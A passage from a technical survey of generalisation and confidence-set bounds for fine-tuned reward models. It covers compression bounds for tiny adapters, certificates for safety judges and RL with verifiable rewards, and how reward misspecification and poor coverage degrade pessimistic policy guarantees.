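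| Task | Gouk and colleagues | Li and Zhang | Ju and colleagues | Even guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 × 10⁶⁹ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.26 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.7 × 10⁶⁹ | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 7.23 | 4.61 |
| MRPC | – | – | 3.83 | 0.69 |
| SST-2 | – | – | 9.71 | 0.69 |

Weighting by the Hessian shrinks the bound by dozens of orders of magnitude. Whether the remaining values are strictly vacuous depends on the cap C. But if the loss is the usual log-loss, a model that ignores its input has a loss lower than the bound on three of the four tasks and nearly equal to it on CIFAR-10.

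The small values are also not guaranteed bounds, because Ju and colleagues took the maximum over the training and test examples, while the theorem needs it over the whole distribution. The theorem also requires twice-differentiable activation functions, which rules out the ReLU units in ResNet-50. It adds an error term of order N^(−3/4), and the supporting lemma on how closely the sample Hessian matches the true one contains the square root of the number of weights. For 8 billion weights that square root is about 89,000, while √N is about 316 for 100,000 comparisons.

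Across seven fine-tuning methods, the measure correlated well with the observed gap between test and training loss, so it could help a developer choose between methods. It isn't enough for a confidence set, because measuring the curvature at one trained network doesn't limit the other rewards in the set.

### Linearised fine-tuning

If the weights stay close enough to θ0, the reward is nearly linear in the change Δ:

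r_θ(x, a) ≈ r_θ0(x, a) + ⟨∇r_θ0(x, a), Δ⟩.

The gradient ∇r_θ0 now serves as a frozen feature vector, with one entry for each of the p weights. The class is a linear head on these features plus a fixed offset, so the linear methods apply again.

There are billions of features, but most have little influence on the comparisons. Let g_i be the difference between the two gradients in comparison i, and let λ₁, λ₂, … be the eigenvalues of the average of g_i g_i′. Each λ_j is the mean square of the gradient difference in one direction, and at most N of them are nonzero. The effective dimension at a threshold ν is

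d_eff(ν) = Σ λ_j/(λ_j + ν).

A direction with λ_j far above ν counts as almost a full dimension, and one far below ν as almost none. With h the average of p(1 − p) over the comparisons, where p is again a winning probability, a quadratic approximation of the likelihood gives an average slack of at most

½·d_eff(ν) + 2hNνD²

for whichever ν makes this smallest. Directions above the threshold cost about half a nat each, as in Wilks' theorem. In the others, the limit on D prevents the class from fitting much noise.

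The table applies this formula to 100,000 comparisons with h = 0.16, the value for an 80% fit. It assumes that g_i has a root-mean-square length of 1 and that D is 10, so A is 10. The three patterns are hypothetical.

| How the gradient differences are spread | Effective dimension | Slack in nats | Slack per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 100,000 directions | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.025 |
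| Falling as 1/j² from the strongest direction | 270 | 200 | 0.002 |
| Evenly over 100 directions | 100 | 50 | 0.0005 |

All three pass the constant-reward test easily, although every one of the 8 billion weights is free to move.

The linear approximation doesn't have to be exact. If it is within e of the true reward function for every compared response and every Δ in the ball, the identity for L(r) − L(r*) implies that the slack grows by at most 2e nats per comparison on average. An error of 0.05 would add at most 0.1 nats, which still passes. Proving such a limit for a large transformer is hard, because a worst-case bound on the second derivatives tends to multiply the layer norms again, and measurements at a few points in the ball don't rule out a large error elsewhere.

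Poor coverage is harder to fix. With 8 billion weights and 100,000 comparisons, the data do not vary along almost 8 billion directions, so they do not constrain how the reward changes along those directions inside the ball. If the gradients for a policy's responses differ from the reference's by a vector of length 0.5 in those directions, some reward in the confidence set is off by up to 0.5·D, or 5 reward units when D is 10. More precise labels on the same pairs would not reduce this error.

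### What the distance to the target means for sample size

Gradient descent on its own leaves the weights unchanged in directions that the examples don't determine. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, study the case where the pretraining and target tasks are both exactly linear, with weight vectors θ_S and θ_T and no label noise. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, fine-tuning ends at a vector that agrees with θ_T in the directions spanned by the examples and with θ_S in directions orthogonal to those. The remaining error comes from the part of θ_T − θ_S outside the span of the examples, weighted by how much the inputs vary there.

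If the inputs vary equally in all d directions, n examples leave a squared error of about (1 − n/d)·‖θ_T − θ_S‖², where ‖θ_T − θ_S‖² is the squared distance between the tasks. With d = 4,096, reaching a squared error of 0.01 takes about 4,055 examples if the squared distance is 1, 2,048 if it is 0.02, and none if it is 0.01.

When some inputs vary more than others, the direction of the difference matters as well as its length. Shachaf and colleagues simulated 1,000 dimensions, 50 of which had five times the variance of the rest. Differences confined to those 50 hurt more when examples were few, but fine-tuning corrected them long before there were as many examples as dimensions. In digit-recognition tasks with 15 examples, a measure that accounts for the variances explained 89% of the variation in accuracy between tasks, compared with 68% for plain squared distance.

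In a deep network, the distance between θ_S and θ_T can be a misleading measure of how hard it is to learn θ_T. If θ_T points in the same direction as θ_S but is three times as long, a one-layer model must learn the extra length direction by direction. A very deep linear network needs only one example under the theorem's assumptions, because its layers can rescale the whole vector together. A pretrained reward that ranks responses correctly but has the wrong scale may therefore be far from the true reward and still be easy to correct.

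For a very wide two-layer ReLU network in the linearised regime, Shachaf and colleagues prove a bound on the loss of

6·‖θ_T − θ_S‖/√n + a term of order √(log n/n).

The number of examples needed to bring the first part down to a given level grows with the square of the distance. Reaching 0.1 takes 3,600 examples at distance 1 and 36 at distance 0.1. In the general version of the theorem, the distance becomes the length of the smallest weight change that, in the linearised network, corrects the pretrained network's errors on the training examples. Label noise would increase this length, because fitting random errors takes large weight changes along directions with small eigenvalues. Human comparisons are noisy, so the guarantee does not carry over to them as it stands.

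### A limited number of gradient steps

Stopping early has much the same effect as a distance limit. In the linearised model, with h close to its starting value of 1/4, T steps of gradient descent at learning rate η cover a fraction

1 − (1 − ηhλ)^T

of the way to the best fit along a direction with eigenvalue λ. With η = 0.00001 and T = 3,000, training gets halfway when λ is about 92, and covers less than 1% of the way when λ is 1. It fits the directions in which the compared responses differ most and hardly touches the rest. Adam, the optimiser that most developers use, rescales the step for each weight and doesn't follow this formula.

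The error bound of Im and Li for clustered features on a frozen backbone applies to this kind of short training run. With K concepts, each with its pair of clusters, and Q examples per cluster, the share of new comparisons that the model ranks wrongly is at most

2KQ²·e^(−Q^(1/4)/6).

The exponential term eventually makes the bound small, but only in enormous samples. With one concept and 100,000 comparisons, Q is 50,000 and the bound is about 400 million. It falls below 1 only when Q reaches about 5.6 billion. The theorem also requires each cluster's spread in every coordinate to be at most 1/(4√Q), so the clusters must be tighter when there is more data. But the spread of real features does not depend on how many examples a developer collects.

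Im and Li fine-tuned every weight of a Llama 2 model on between 1 and 16 personas, using statements that each persona would or would not endorse. Margins on both training and test statements grew more slowly as the number of personas increased, which supports the qualitative prediction that training on more concepts slows margin growth. These results extend the trend beyond the theorem, which covers only the frozen backbone, but they give no error bound for a fully fine-tuned model.

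## Charging a fitted adapter for its description length

The bounds for adapter classes and norm balls give every member of a class the same capacity term. If a developer trains a rank-16 adapter, the term reflects the size of the whole rank-16 class, even if the trained adapter takes very little information to describe. In PAC-Bayes compression bounds, the term instead grows with the number of bits needed to describe the trained weight update. The developer must fix the code for describing updates before seeing the data, but can then train in whatever way works best.

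### How the charge works

A code assigns each possible update h a string of |h| bits, from which a decoder that already has the frozen network can rebuild the update. No string may be the beginning of another, so that the decoder can detect where each one ends. Kraft's inequality then guarantees that the numbers 2^(−|h|) sum to at most 1 over all updates, so they can serve as prior weights that halve with every extra bit.

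For an update fixed in advance and n independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality says that the true error exceeds the training error by more than t with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Suppose we allow update h a failure probability of δ·2^(−|h|). These allowances add up to at most δ, and solving for t gives

true error ≤ training error + √( (|h|·log 2 + log(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

This holds for all updates at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the developer can choose an update after seeing the data. Each bit in the update's description adds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, to the capacity term. If every update takes the same number of bits b, the capacity term is the same as for a finite class with 2^b members. A variable-length code makes the term smaller when training finds an update that compresses well.

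The description has to include everything about the update that depended on the data. According to Lamb and colleagues, recording which of K configurations the developer chose takes log₂ K bits, rounded up, so a search over a thousand configurations adds only 10 bits. The frozen network adds no bits if it is independent of the sample.

PAC-Bayes theory dates from the 1990s. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues later applied compression bounds to large language models using SubLoRA, which trains low-rank adapters within a random low-dimensional subspace. Their bounds apply to next-token prediction. In 2026, two groups used much smaller adapters to bound the error of fine-tuned safety judges and the accuracy of models trained by reinforcement learning.

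### From low-rank adapters to 80 bits

The number of parameters in a LoRA adapter grows with the width of the network. LoRA-XS, introduced in 2024, removes this dependence. It approximates each frozen matrix by its r strongest singular directions, W₀ ≈ UΣV′, and trains only a small r × r matrix R:

W = W₀ + UΣRV′.

TinyLoRA, which John Morris and colleagues introduced in 2026, further reduces the number of trained parameters in R. It sets R = v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u, where the P_i are fixed random matrices, and trains only the u numbers v₁ to v_u. The decoder can compute U, Σ and V from the frozen weights and regenerate the P_i from a random seed. In the tied variant, all the adapted matrices in a layer share the same u numbers.

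Llama Guard 3 8B, a model that classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, has 32 layers. With u = 1, the tied variant trains 32 numbers. Rounding each number to 2 bits restricts it to −1, 0 or 1, multiplied by a scale, and storing all 32 takes 64 bits. If each layer has its own 16-bit scale, the scales take another 512 bits, for a total of 576. Lamb and colleagues' variant LoRA-GT uses one scale for the whole network, which reduces the total to 64 + 16 = 80 bits.

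An even shorter code of 51 bits would be enough for the 32 numbers, because a choice among three values carries only 1.6 bits of information. But the 80 bits don't cover the whole description. The code that Lamb and colleagues use also records the length of the string, which takes 11 bits here, the random seed, and configuration choices, which take a few bits.

### Certificates for safety judges

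Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned five guardrail models on four labelled datasets to classify prompts, responses or whole conversations as safe or unsafe. Two models came from the Llama Guard 3 family and three from Qwen3Guard, and they had 0.6 to 8 billion weights. They trained each adapter in the ordinary way on all the training examples, rounded its parameters to 2 or 4 bits, compressed the result where that helped, and computed a bound from the error on the same examples. Their bound uses a sharper inequality than Hoeffding's, which lowers the certified error by about 0.015 on average.

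The table gives the range over the five models. All errors are for the rounded adapters, and the certificates hold with 95% probability.

| Dataset | Examples | Test error, LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certified error, LoRA-XS | Certified error, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.087–0.112 | 0.143–0.204 | 0.961–0.996 | 0.360–0.395 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.080–0.116 | 0.134–0.202 | 0.885–0.965 | 0.258–0.305 |
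| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 0.106–0.118 | 0.139–0.282 | 0.315–0.397 | 0.178–0.322 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.140–0.146 | 0.162–0.213 | 0.213–0.243 | 0.169–0.226 |

The table has no certified-error column for ordinary LoRA because its bound was vacuous in every case. On BeaverTails, its descriptions took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. In the simple formula, even 0.8 million bits add 0.96 to the training error. An 80-bit string with its 11-bit length code adds only 0.01 on BeaverTails and 0.20 on Egida, which has far fewer examples.

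On BeaverTails, LoRA-GT's short descriptions came with a test error 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's. Most of this difference was there before rounding, so it comes mainly from the narrower class. Rounding LoRA-GT adapters also raised their training loss, by an average of 0.065 at 2 bits and 0.004 at 4 bits. The average certificate was better at 2 bits on the two small datasets, where each bit matters more, and at 4 bits on the two large ones.

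Lamb and colleagues also certify the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. This is closer to what a likelihood confidence set requires, because the likelihood depends on the probabilities a model assigns and not only on which label it rates more probable. On BeaverTails, the certified Brier scores for LoRA-GT were between 0.129 and 0.160, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%.

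Despite its vacuous bounds, LoRA had the lowest test error of the three types of adapter for all five models on BeaverTails. A developer who wants a guarantee for a LoRA judge can hold out m examples and add √(log(1/δ)/(2m)) to the error on them, however many parameters the adapter has. Holding out 10% of Egida's examples gives m = 79 and an added term of 0.14. In the comparison by Lamb and colleagues, held-out bounds became tighter than compression bounds when the held-out share reached about 10% on the two small datasets and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two bounds were always within 0.03 of each other. The main practical advantage of compression bounds is that a developer with few labels can train on all of them.

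### Certificates for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code with unit tests. It does not use a reward model fitted to human preferences. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained compression bounds for Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-weight model trained this way on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

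The bound counts only the bits needed to describe the final update, so their method trains a small adapter using a larger one that isn't counted. They first trained a teacher with a rank-64 LoRA adapter, which has millions of parameters. Then they trained a TinyLoRA student, which generated its own answers and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each token. The student had 16 trainable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in total. They rounded these to five levels and encoded the more common levels with shorter strings, which brought each adapter to between 3,426 and 7,987 bits.

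The simple bound doesn't account for the randomness in how a language model samples its answers. Zhu, Alur and Kang rewrite the sampling so that all the randomness comes from noise drawn independently of the update. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the update, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to the prompts and the noise in turn.

For mathematics, with 456,285 prompts and a 7,726-bit description, their formula subtracts about 8.6 percentage points from the measured accuracy, and another 2.2 points because they measured accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 prompts. For database queries, having 2.5 million prompts reduces the total subtraction to about 6 points. In all four domains, the certified accuracy was 9 to 51 points higher than the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Ordinary LoRA again gave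 only vacuous bounds for the 4-billion-weight model, at every level of rounding.

These certificates show that training added something that carries over to new prompts from the same source, but they don't cover prompts of a different kind. To test performance on those, Zhu, Alur and Kang evaluated each student on labelled examples from the other three domains. In three of the twelve cases, the resulting bound did not exceed the original model's accuracy.

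### From a description length to a slack

Both groups certify the average performance of one fitted model. A similar certificate for a reward model would bound how often it wrongly predicts people's choices, but FREEHAND needs a set that contains the true reward.

Description lengths can still supply a slack for such a set. The argument comes from *Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2019), which constructs confidence sets that are valid in finite samples for any statistical model with a likelihood. The paper treats models in general, and the application to reward adapters below is derived from its argument.

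Let W be a wide class of rewards that contains the true reward r*, for example all rewards the full network can compute. Let r_h be the reward the network computes after update h.

1. For a fixed h, the likelihood ratio e^(L(r_h) − L(r*)) has an average of 1 over the choices people might have made, because the true probabilities cancel.
2. Multiply each ratio by 2^(−|h|) and add up the results over all h. By Kraft's inequality, the average of this sum is at most 1.
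3. By Markov's inequality, the sum exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ.
4. No single term can be larger than the whole sum. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every update h satisfies

L(r*) ≥ L(r_h) − |h|·log 2 − log(1/δ).

The confidence set is therefore

{ r in W : L(r) ≥ L(r_h) − |h|·log 2 − log(1/δ) },

where h can be whichever update the developer found by training on the same comparisons. The set contains the true reward with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as W does, choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and neither θ0 nor the code depends on the labels. The size of W does not appear anywhere in the slack.

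Wasserman and colleagues briefly mention this construction with an arbitrary prior in place of the code. They warn that averaging the likelihood over the prior is usually intractable. A code avoids the averaging because a single term of the sum gives a valid, slightly larger set.

An 80-bit update has a slack of 80·log 2 + log(1/0.05), or about 58 nats, if the developer fixes the 80-bit format in advance. With the 11-bit length code, the slack is 66 nats. The table converts some of the description lengths from the two sets of experiments into slacks for 100,000 comparisons.

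| Update | Bits | Slack in nats | Slack per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-GT, one scale for the network | 80 | 58 | 0.0006 |
| The same adapter with a scale for each layer | 576 | 402 | 0.004 |
| TinyLoRA student, programming | 3,426 | 2,378 | 0.024 |
| TinyLoRA student, database queries | 7,987 | 5,539 | 0.055 |
| Shortest ordinary LoRA on BeaverTails | 800,000 | 555,000 | 5.5 |

The constant-reward test now uses the coded update's log-loss instead of the best fit's. With an 80-bit update, a model that is right 52% of the time and 52% confident in its predictions would pass. With the ordinary LoRA adapter, a model would fail however well it fit the data.

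None of these adapters is a reward model, and it is uncertain how well 80 bits could fit human preferences. A newly attached reward head has thousands of random weights, and 80 bits are too few to make them useful. The judges in Lamb and colleagues' experiments avoid this problem because they answer in words, which the model can already produce. A developer could also avoid it by defining the reward as the log-odds of an approving answer, or by starting from a reward model trained on separate comparisons.

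### A smaller slack without compression

If the developer can hold out some comparisons, coverage doesn't require a short description. In the main construction of Wasserman and colleagues, the developer splits the data in two and fits any model to the first part. The confidence set contains every reward in W whose log-likelihood on the second part is within log(1/δ) of that model's. At δ = 0.05 the slack is 3 nats, even if the developer trained all 8 billion weights. The fitted model is fixed with respect to the second part, so step 1 applies to it directly and no sum is needed.

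The set is larger than a slack of 3 nats suggests. Wasserman and colleagues point out that the usual likelihood set measures the shortfall from the best fit to the same data, while theirs measures it from a model fitted without those data. That model fits the second part of the data less well than the best fit does, so the set can include more rewards. For normal data with an unknown mean in d dimensions, split into two equal parts, the squared radius is roughly 4d/n for n observations in total. It is about d/n for the usual set, so the new set is about twice as wide.

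Later work finds a similar loss of efficiency in other standard models. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes an analysis in which the radii of these sets were less than twice those of the usual sets. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) puts the typical loss at a factor of 2 to 4 for parametric models. It calls the loss unclear for nonparametric models, where sometimes no other valid test exists.

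Under the same quadratic approximation, a linear head with 4,096 weights fitted to one half of the data falls short of the best fit to the other half by about 4,096 nats. With 50,000 comparisons in each half, the set's total slack relative to the best fit is then about 0.08 nats per comparison, which passes the 80% test that the slack from bracket counting failed. The approximation affects only the estimated size of the set. The guarantee that the set contains the true reward is exact if the true reward is linear in the features.

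### Slack and membership

W determines which rewards are eligible, and the slack determines how much worse than the reference model an eligible reward may fit the comparisons. A short description reduces the slack but removes no rewards from W, and if W is wide, many of them can fit the comparisons equally well.

A reward that agrees with the coded update on every compared response but reverses its ranking of all the others has exactly the same likelihood. If W contains that reward, so does the confidence set, whatever the slack. A full network with 8 billion weights can closely approximate many such rewards. For a policy that produces responses unlike those in the data, the worst reward in the set is then about as bad as W allows, so FREEHAND will avoid that policy however good it is.

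A reward that reverses every preference on one subject can survive too, but only if very few of the comparisons are about that subject. With an 80% fit, each reversal uses 0.83 nats, so a slack of 58 nats allows about 70 reversals, or 0.07% of 100,000 comparisons.

Rewards that fit better than the coded update belong to the set as well, and in a wide class there may be very many of them. Measured from the best fit in W, whose log-loss is ℓ_W, the total slack is

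N·(ℓ_h − ℓ_W) + |h|·log 2 + log(1/δ),

where ℓ_h is the coded update's log-loss. If some setting of the 8 billion weights memorises the labels and ℓ_h is 0.5, the first term alone is 50,000 nats, and the set again includes every reward in W that memorises the compared pairs.

So the capacity term comes back when we ask how wide the set is. Wasserman and colleagues prove a bound on the width of the set from their two-part construction. It uses the Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities that two rewards assign to people's choices and runs from 0 to 1. The bound is of order

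η + ε + √(log(1/δ)/n),

where n is the number of comparisons in the second part. The quantity η measures the error of the model fitted to the first part, and ε grows with the bracketing number of W. For a class with d parameters, ε² is about d/n, leaving out a logarithmic factor. With 8 billion parameters and 50,000 comparisons, that is 160,000, while the squared Hellinger distance can never exceed 1. The bound says nothing about the width, even though the slack is only 3 nats. Even if the set were narrow, FREEHAND's guarantee would still need a coverage coefficient.

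Description lengths are more useful when W is moderately small. Suppose W contains the linear heads on frozen features, and the best head has a log-loss of 0.50. If an 80-bit update reaches 0.55, the total slack is 5,058 nats, or 0.05 per comparison, a tenth of what bracket counting gave for the same class. The update doesn't have to be a linear head, because the inequality compares it directly with the true reward. But its log-loss can't fall much below 0.52, because the best fit in a class with 4,096 weights gains about 2,048 nats from fitting noise, and an 80-bit update very probably can't gain more than 58 nats that way.

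At the other extreme, W could contain only the 2^80 rewards that the short code can describe. The slack is still 58 nats, but the set is also narrow because so few rewards are eligible. However, the true reward must be one of those 2^80.

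## When the true reward lies outside the class

People's preferences are unlikely to match one of 2^80 coded rewards exactly, or to be exactly linear in 4,096 frozen features. Latham and Moharrami warn that fitting a linear head does not establish that the true reward is linear in those features. If it isn't, the best fit still converges as comparisons accumulate, but to a wrong reward, and the confidence set shrinks around that reward.

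### The pseudo-true reward

The classic analysis is by White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*. White showed that a maximum-likelihood fit converges to a well-defined limit even when the model is wrong. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, identifies the limit with a short argument. By the law of large numbers, the average log-likelihood of a reward r tends to its expected value, which has two parts:

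expected log-likelihood per comparison = −(noise in people's choices) − (divergence of r from the truth).

The noise is the same for every r, so the reward with the highest likelihood is the one with the smallest divergence. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the first response truly wins with probability p and the reward r gives it probability q, the divergence on that comparison is

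p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The pseudo-true reward, r°, is the member of G with the smallest average divergence over the comparison data. If G contains the true reward, the two agree on every comparison. Otherwise, r° is the closest member of G, and which member is closest depends on the pairs the developer collected.

The likelihood confidence set shrinks towards r° as the number of comparisons, N, grows. If a reward's divergence exceeds that of r° by g nats per comparison, its log-likelihood is lower by about gN nats. With a fixed number of parameters, the set's slack grows only with log N, so the set eventually excludes every such reward.

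The usual slack may even be too small to keep r° in the set. White warns that standard likelihood-ratio tests are invalid under misspecification, because they rely on the model describing the noise correctly. For example, if a reward predicts 95% for a kind of comparison that people split evenly, the squared prediction error averages 0.45, while the model's variance formula gives 0.05. The best fit can therefore vary much more from sample to sample than the formula implies.

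### A feature that measures only length

Suppose people care only about quality. A good answer has a true reward of 2 and a bad one has 0. Every comparison is between a good answer and a bad one, where one is long and the other is short, and the long answer is the good one in 80% of pairs. The frozen network has a single feature, which is 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones, so the fitted reward is a weight w times that feature.

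The good answer wins with probability σ(2), or 88%. The long answer therefore wins with probability 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.728. The likelihood is highest when σ(w) equals this value, so w tends to log(0.728/0.272), or about 0.99.

With 10,000 comparisons, the usual 95% interval for w is 0.99 ± 0.044. This interval is accurate for the pseudo-true weight, which is based on length alone, because the longer answer is preferred 72.8% of the time. But it excludes 0, the right weight for length, since making an answer longer without improving it adds nothing to the true reward. With a million comparisons, the interval narrows to about 0.99 ± 0.0044.

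Planning against the worst reward in the set does not help, because every reward in it gives a gain of at least 0.94 for replacing a short answer with a long one. Since the rewards all favor the longer answer, FREEHAND does not become more cautious. But the true gain from padding an answer is zero, and swapping a short good answer for a long bad one has a true loss of 2. Length is a useful guide on the collected pairs, where always picking the longer answer gives an average true reward of 1.6, compared with 1 for picking at random, but it misleads when a policy changes length without changing quality.

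Keeping w = 0, the right weight for length, in the set would require a slack of at least 0.108N, or 1,080 nats for 10,000 comparisons, because the log-loss per comparison is 0.585 nats for the best fit and 0.693 for w = 0. But w = 0 is also the constant reward, so this class fails the constant-reward test at that same slack. Any set wide enough to contain the right weight for length is therefore uninformative.

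The pseudo-true weight also depends on how often length and quality go together in the data:

| Share of pairs in which the longer answer is better | Limit of the fitted weight | Slack per comparison needed to keep w = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.012 |
| 80% | 0.99 | 0.108 |
| 90% | 1.42 | 0.199 |
| 100% | 2 | 0.328 |

When G excludes the true reward, the mix of pairs determines which reward the fit converges to. The mix would affect only the speed of convergence if G contained the true reward.

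*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves the corresponding result for direct preference optimization (DPO), where the class contains the rewards implied by the policies the model can represent. DPO finds the reward in this class with the smallest divergence from the true preference probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. In the paper's main example, three responses have true rewards 1, 2 and 0, but the class contains only rewards of the form (α, −α, 0). If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, α tends to 1. The fitted reward then ranks the best response last, and the trained policy gets a lower average true reward than the one it started from, even with unlimited data whose only noise is Bradley–Terry noise. If all three pairs were compared equally often, α would be about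 −0.43 and the best response would rank first.

### Adding an approximation term

One way to repair the guarantee is to stop requiring that the set contain the true reward, and require only that it contain a good approximation. Suppose some r̄ in G gives every response a reward within ε_app of the true one, apart from a constant for each prompt. The reward difference on any pair is then off by at most 2ε_app, and the divergence is at most ε_app²/2 nats per comparison. The slack has to grow from ζ to about

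ζ + N·ε_app²/2,

plus a smaller allowance for chance. With ε_app = 0.05 and 100,000 comparisons, the extra term is 125 nats, and chance can add a few dozen more.

In *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Yang (2023) widen a confidence set in the same way, adding a bias term to the statistical term so that the set contains the best approximation. They study agents that collect new data as they learn.

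With the larger slack, the proof behind FREEHAND still works, with two changes. The chosen policy's worst-case score can now exceed its true score, but by no more than 2ε_app. And the rewards in the set predict choices with a mean squared error of order capacity/N + ε_app², instead of capacity/N alone. Leaving out a universal constant, the chosen policy's shortfall is at most

2ε_app + C·κ·√( log(N_G(1/N)/δ)/N + ε_app² ).

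As the number of comparisons N grows, the capacity term goes to zero, but (2 + C·κ)·ε_app remains. If rewards range from 0 to 1, κ is 5.1. With C = 3 and ε_app = 0.05, the remaining error is about 0.87, almost the whole reward range.

More comparisons cannot reduce ε_app, because it depends only on the true reward and the class the developer fixed in advance. The repair also requires the developer to know an upper bound on ε_app. If the developer keeps the original slack instead, a large enough dataset can push r̄ out of the set and make the guarantee fail.

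### Why coverage multiplies the error

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) gives a more optimistic bound for linear rewards. It adds only 2ε_app to the policy's error, with no coverage coefficient multiplying it. An example with four responses to one prompt shows that this term is too small in general.

| Response | Length | Politeness | True reward | Close linear reward | Fitted reward |
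|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Slightly longer | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Polite | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Very long | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

The reward 0.05 + 0.5 × politeness is within 0.05 of the truth for all four responses. But suppose the data contain only comparisons of the plain response with the slightly longer one and with the polite one. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood matches both reward differences exactly by giving length a weight of 1 and politeness a weight of 0.5. The very long response then gets the highest fitted reward. With little or no penalty for departing from the reference policy, a policy that chooses this response loses 0.45 in true reward compared with the polite response. This loss exceeds the added term 2ε_app, which is only 0.1.

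The loss is this large because the compared responses differ in length by only 0.1, so a small error in their reward difference grows tenfold when the policy moves a full unit in length.

In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) call this effect misspecification amplification. They study regression on numerical labels, where an input can be up to C∞ times as common in the test data as in the training data. Even with infinite data, least squares can have a squared test error of nearly C∞·ε_app², although some function in the class has a squared error of at most ε_app² on every input.

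Their proof uses a class of two functions. With C∞ = 25 and ε_app = 0.1, one function is off by 0.1 everywhere, and the other is off by just under 0.5 on 4% of the training inputs and exact on the rest. The second has a slightly lower training error, so least squares picks it. If all the test inputs come from that 4%, its test error is nearly 0.5, while the first function's is 0.1.

Amortila and colleagues design a method without this amplification. It compares the squared errors of each candidate function with those of every other function in the class. Each comparison uses only the inputs where the two predictions differ by more than a threshold of at least 3ε_app, so a candidate can't offset a large error in one region with many tiny advantages elsewhere. In large samples, the squared test error is of order ε_app², with no factor of C∞. A matching result for human comparisons would remove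 the largest factor from the repaired bound, but their theorem covers numerical labels and a finite class.

### The factor √d

When a learner can choose its own data, a different multiplier appears. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, consider a learner that picks actions and observes their exact rewards, which are within ε_app of a linear function of d features. With about 4d·log log d well-chosen queries, it can find an action whose reward is within roughly

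2ε_app·(1 + √(2d))

of the best. For d = 4,096 this takes about 35,000 queries, and the guaranteed error is 183·ε_app. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, the features would have to be accurate to within about 0.005 for the guarantee to say anything.

The factor √d comes from coverage. Lattimore and colleagues choose the queries using the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, which implies that even the best design leaves some action with a linear coverage coefficient of √d. The coefficient can be much larger for a dataset that wasn't designed for coverage.

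Demanding a smaller error can be extremely expensive. For some sets of features, getting within δ of the best action takes at least

½·exp( (d − 1)/8 · (ε_app/δ)² )

queries. With d = 4,096 and δ = 5ε_app, that is about 390 million. Lattimore and colleagues adapted the argument from Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*. In tasks with H steps, Du and colleagues proved that an approximation error of order √(H/d) can force a learner to sample exponentially many trajectories, even if it knows exactly how its actions change the environment. They also show that almost all feature extractors lead to hard cases in their construction.

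These results concern the worst case over actions. Lattimore and colleagues note that when new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, ordinary least squares has a mean squared error of order d/n + ε_app² for n examples, with no factor of d on the second term. A reward model can therefore predict new comparisons from that distribution almost as well as the best member of its class, yet be far off on the responses that a trained policy produces.

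### Worst-case and average-case error

The repaired bound assumes that r̄ is close to the true reward for every response. An average-case assumption is easier to satisfy, since it requires only a small mean squared error on the compared responses. But the member of the class with the smallest worst-case error can differ from the one with the smallest mean squared error. In the length example, the worst-case error is smallest at w = 0, which is off by exactly 2 on every pair. The mean squared error is smallest at w = 1.2, which is off by 0.8 on four pairs in five and by 3.2 on the fifth. Maximum likelihood, also an average-case criterion, gives w = 0.99.

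FREEHAND needs more coverage when only the average error is small. The original guarantee doesn't require the data to cover the chosen policy, because the set contains the true reward. If r̄ is uniformly close to the true reward, it can take its place, which weakens the guarantee by 2ε_app. But if r̄ is close only on the compared responses, its score for the chosen policy may be far from the true score. The data must then cover both the target policy and the policy FREEHAND chooses, which isn't known in advance.

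Li and Yang show that an agent can tolerate errors that are large for some actions if they are small on average under the policies it follows. Regret, the total reward lost over K episodes, grows at most as √K + K·ε_local, multiplied by a polynomial in the number of steps and the complexity of the class, where ε_local is the average error under those policies. The bound on the average loss per episode therefore tends to a multiple of ε_local instead of zero. This guarantee depends on the agent running each new policy and learning from the results, which FREEHAND cannot do with a fixed set of comparisons.

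Amortila and colleagues prove that, under an average-case assumption, no method that must return a member of the class can avoid amplification. If the class contains only the function with its errors concentrated on 4% of the inputs, the method has to return that function.

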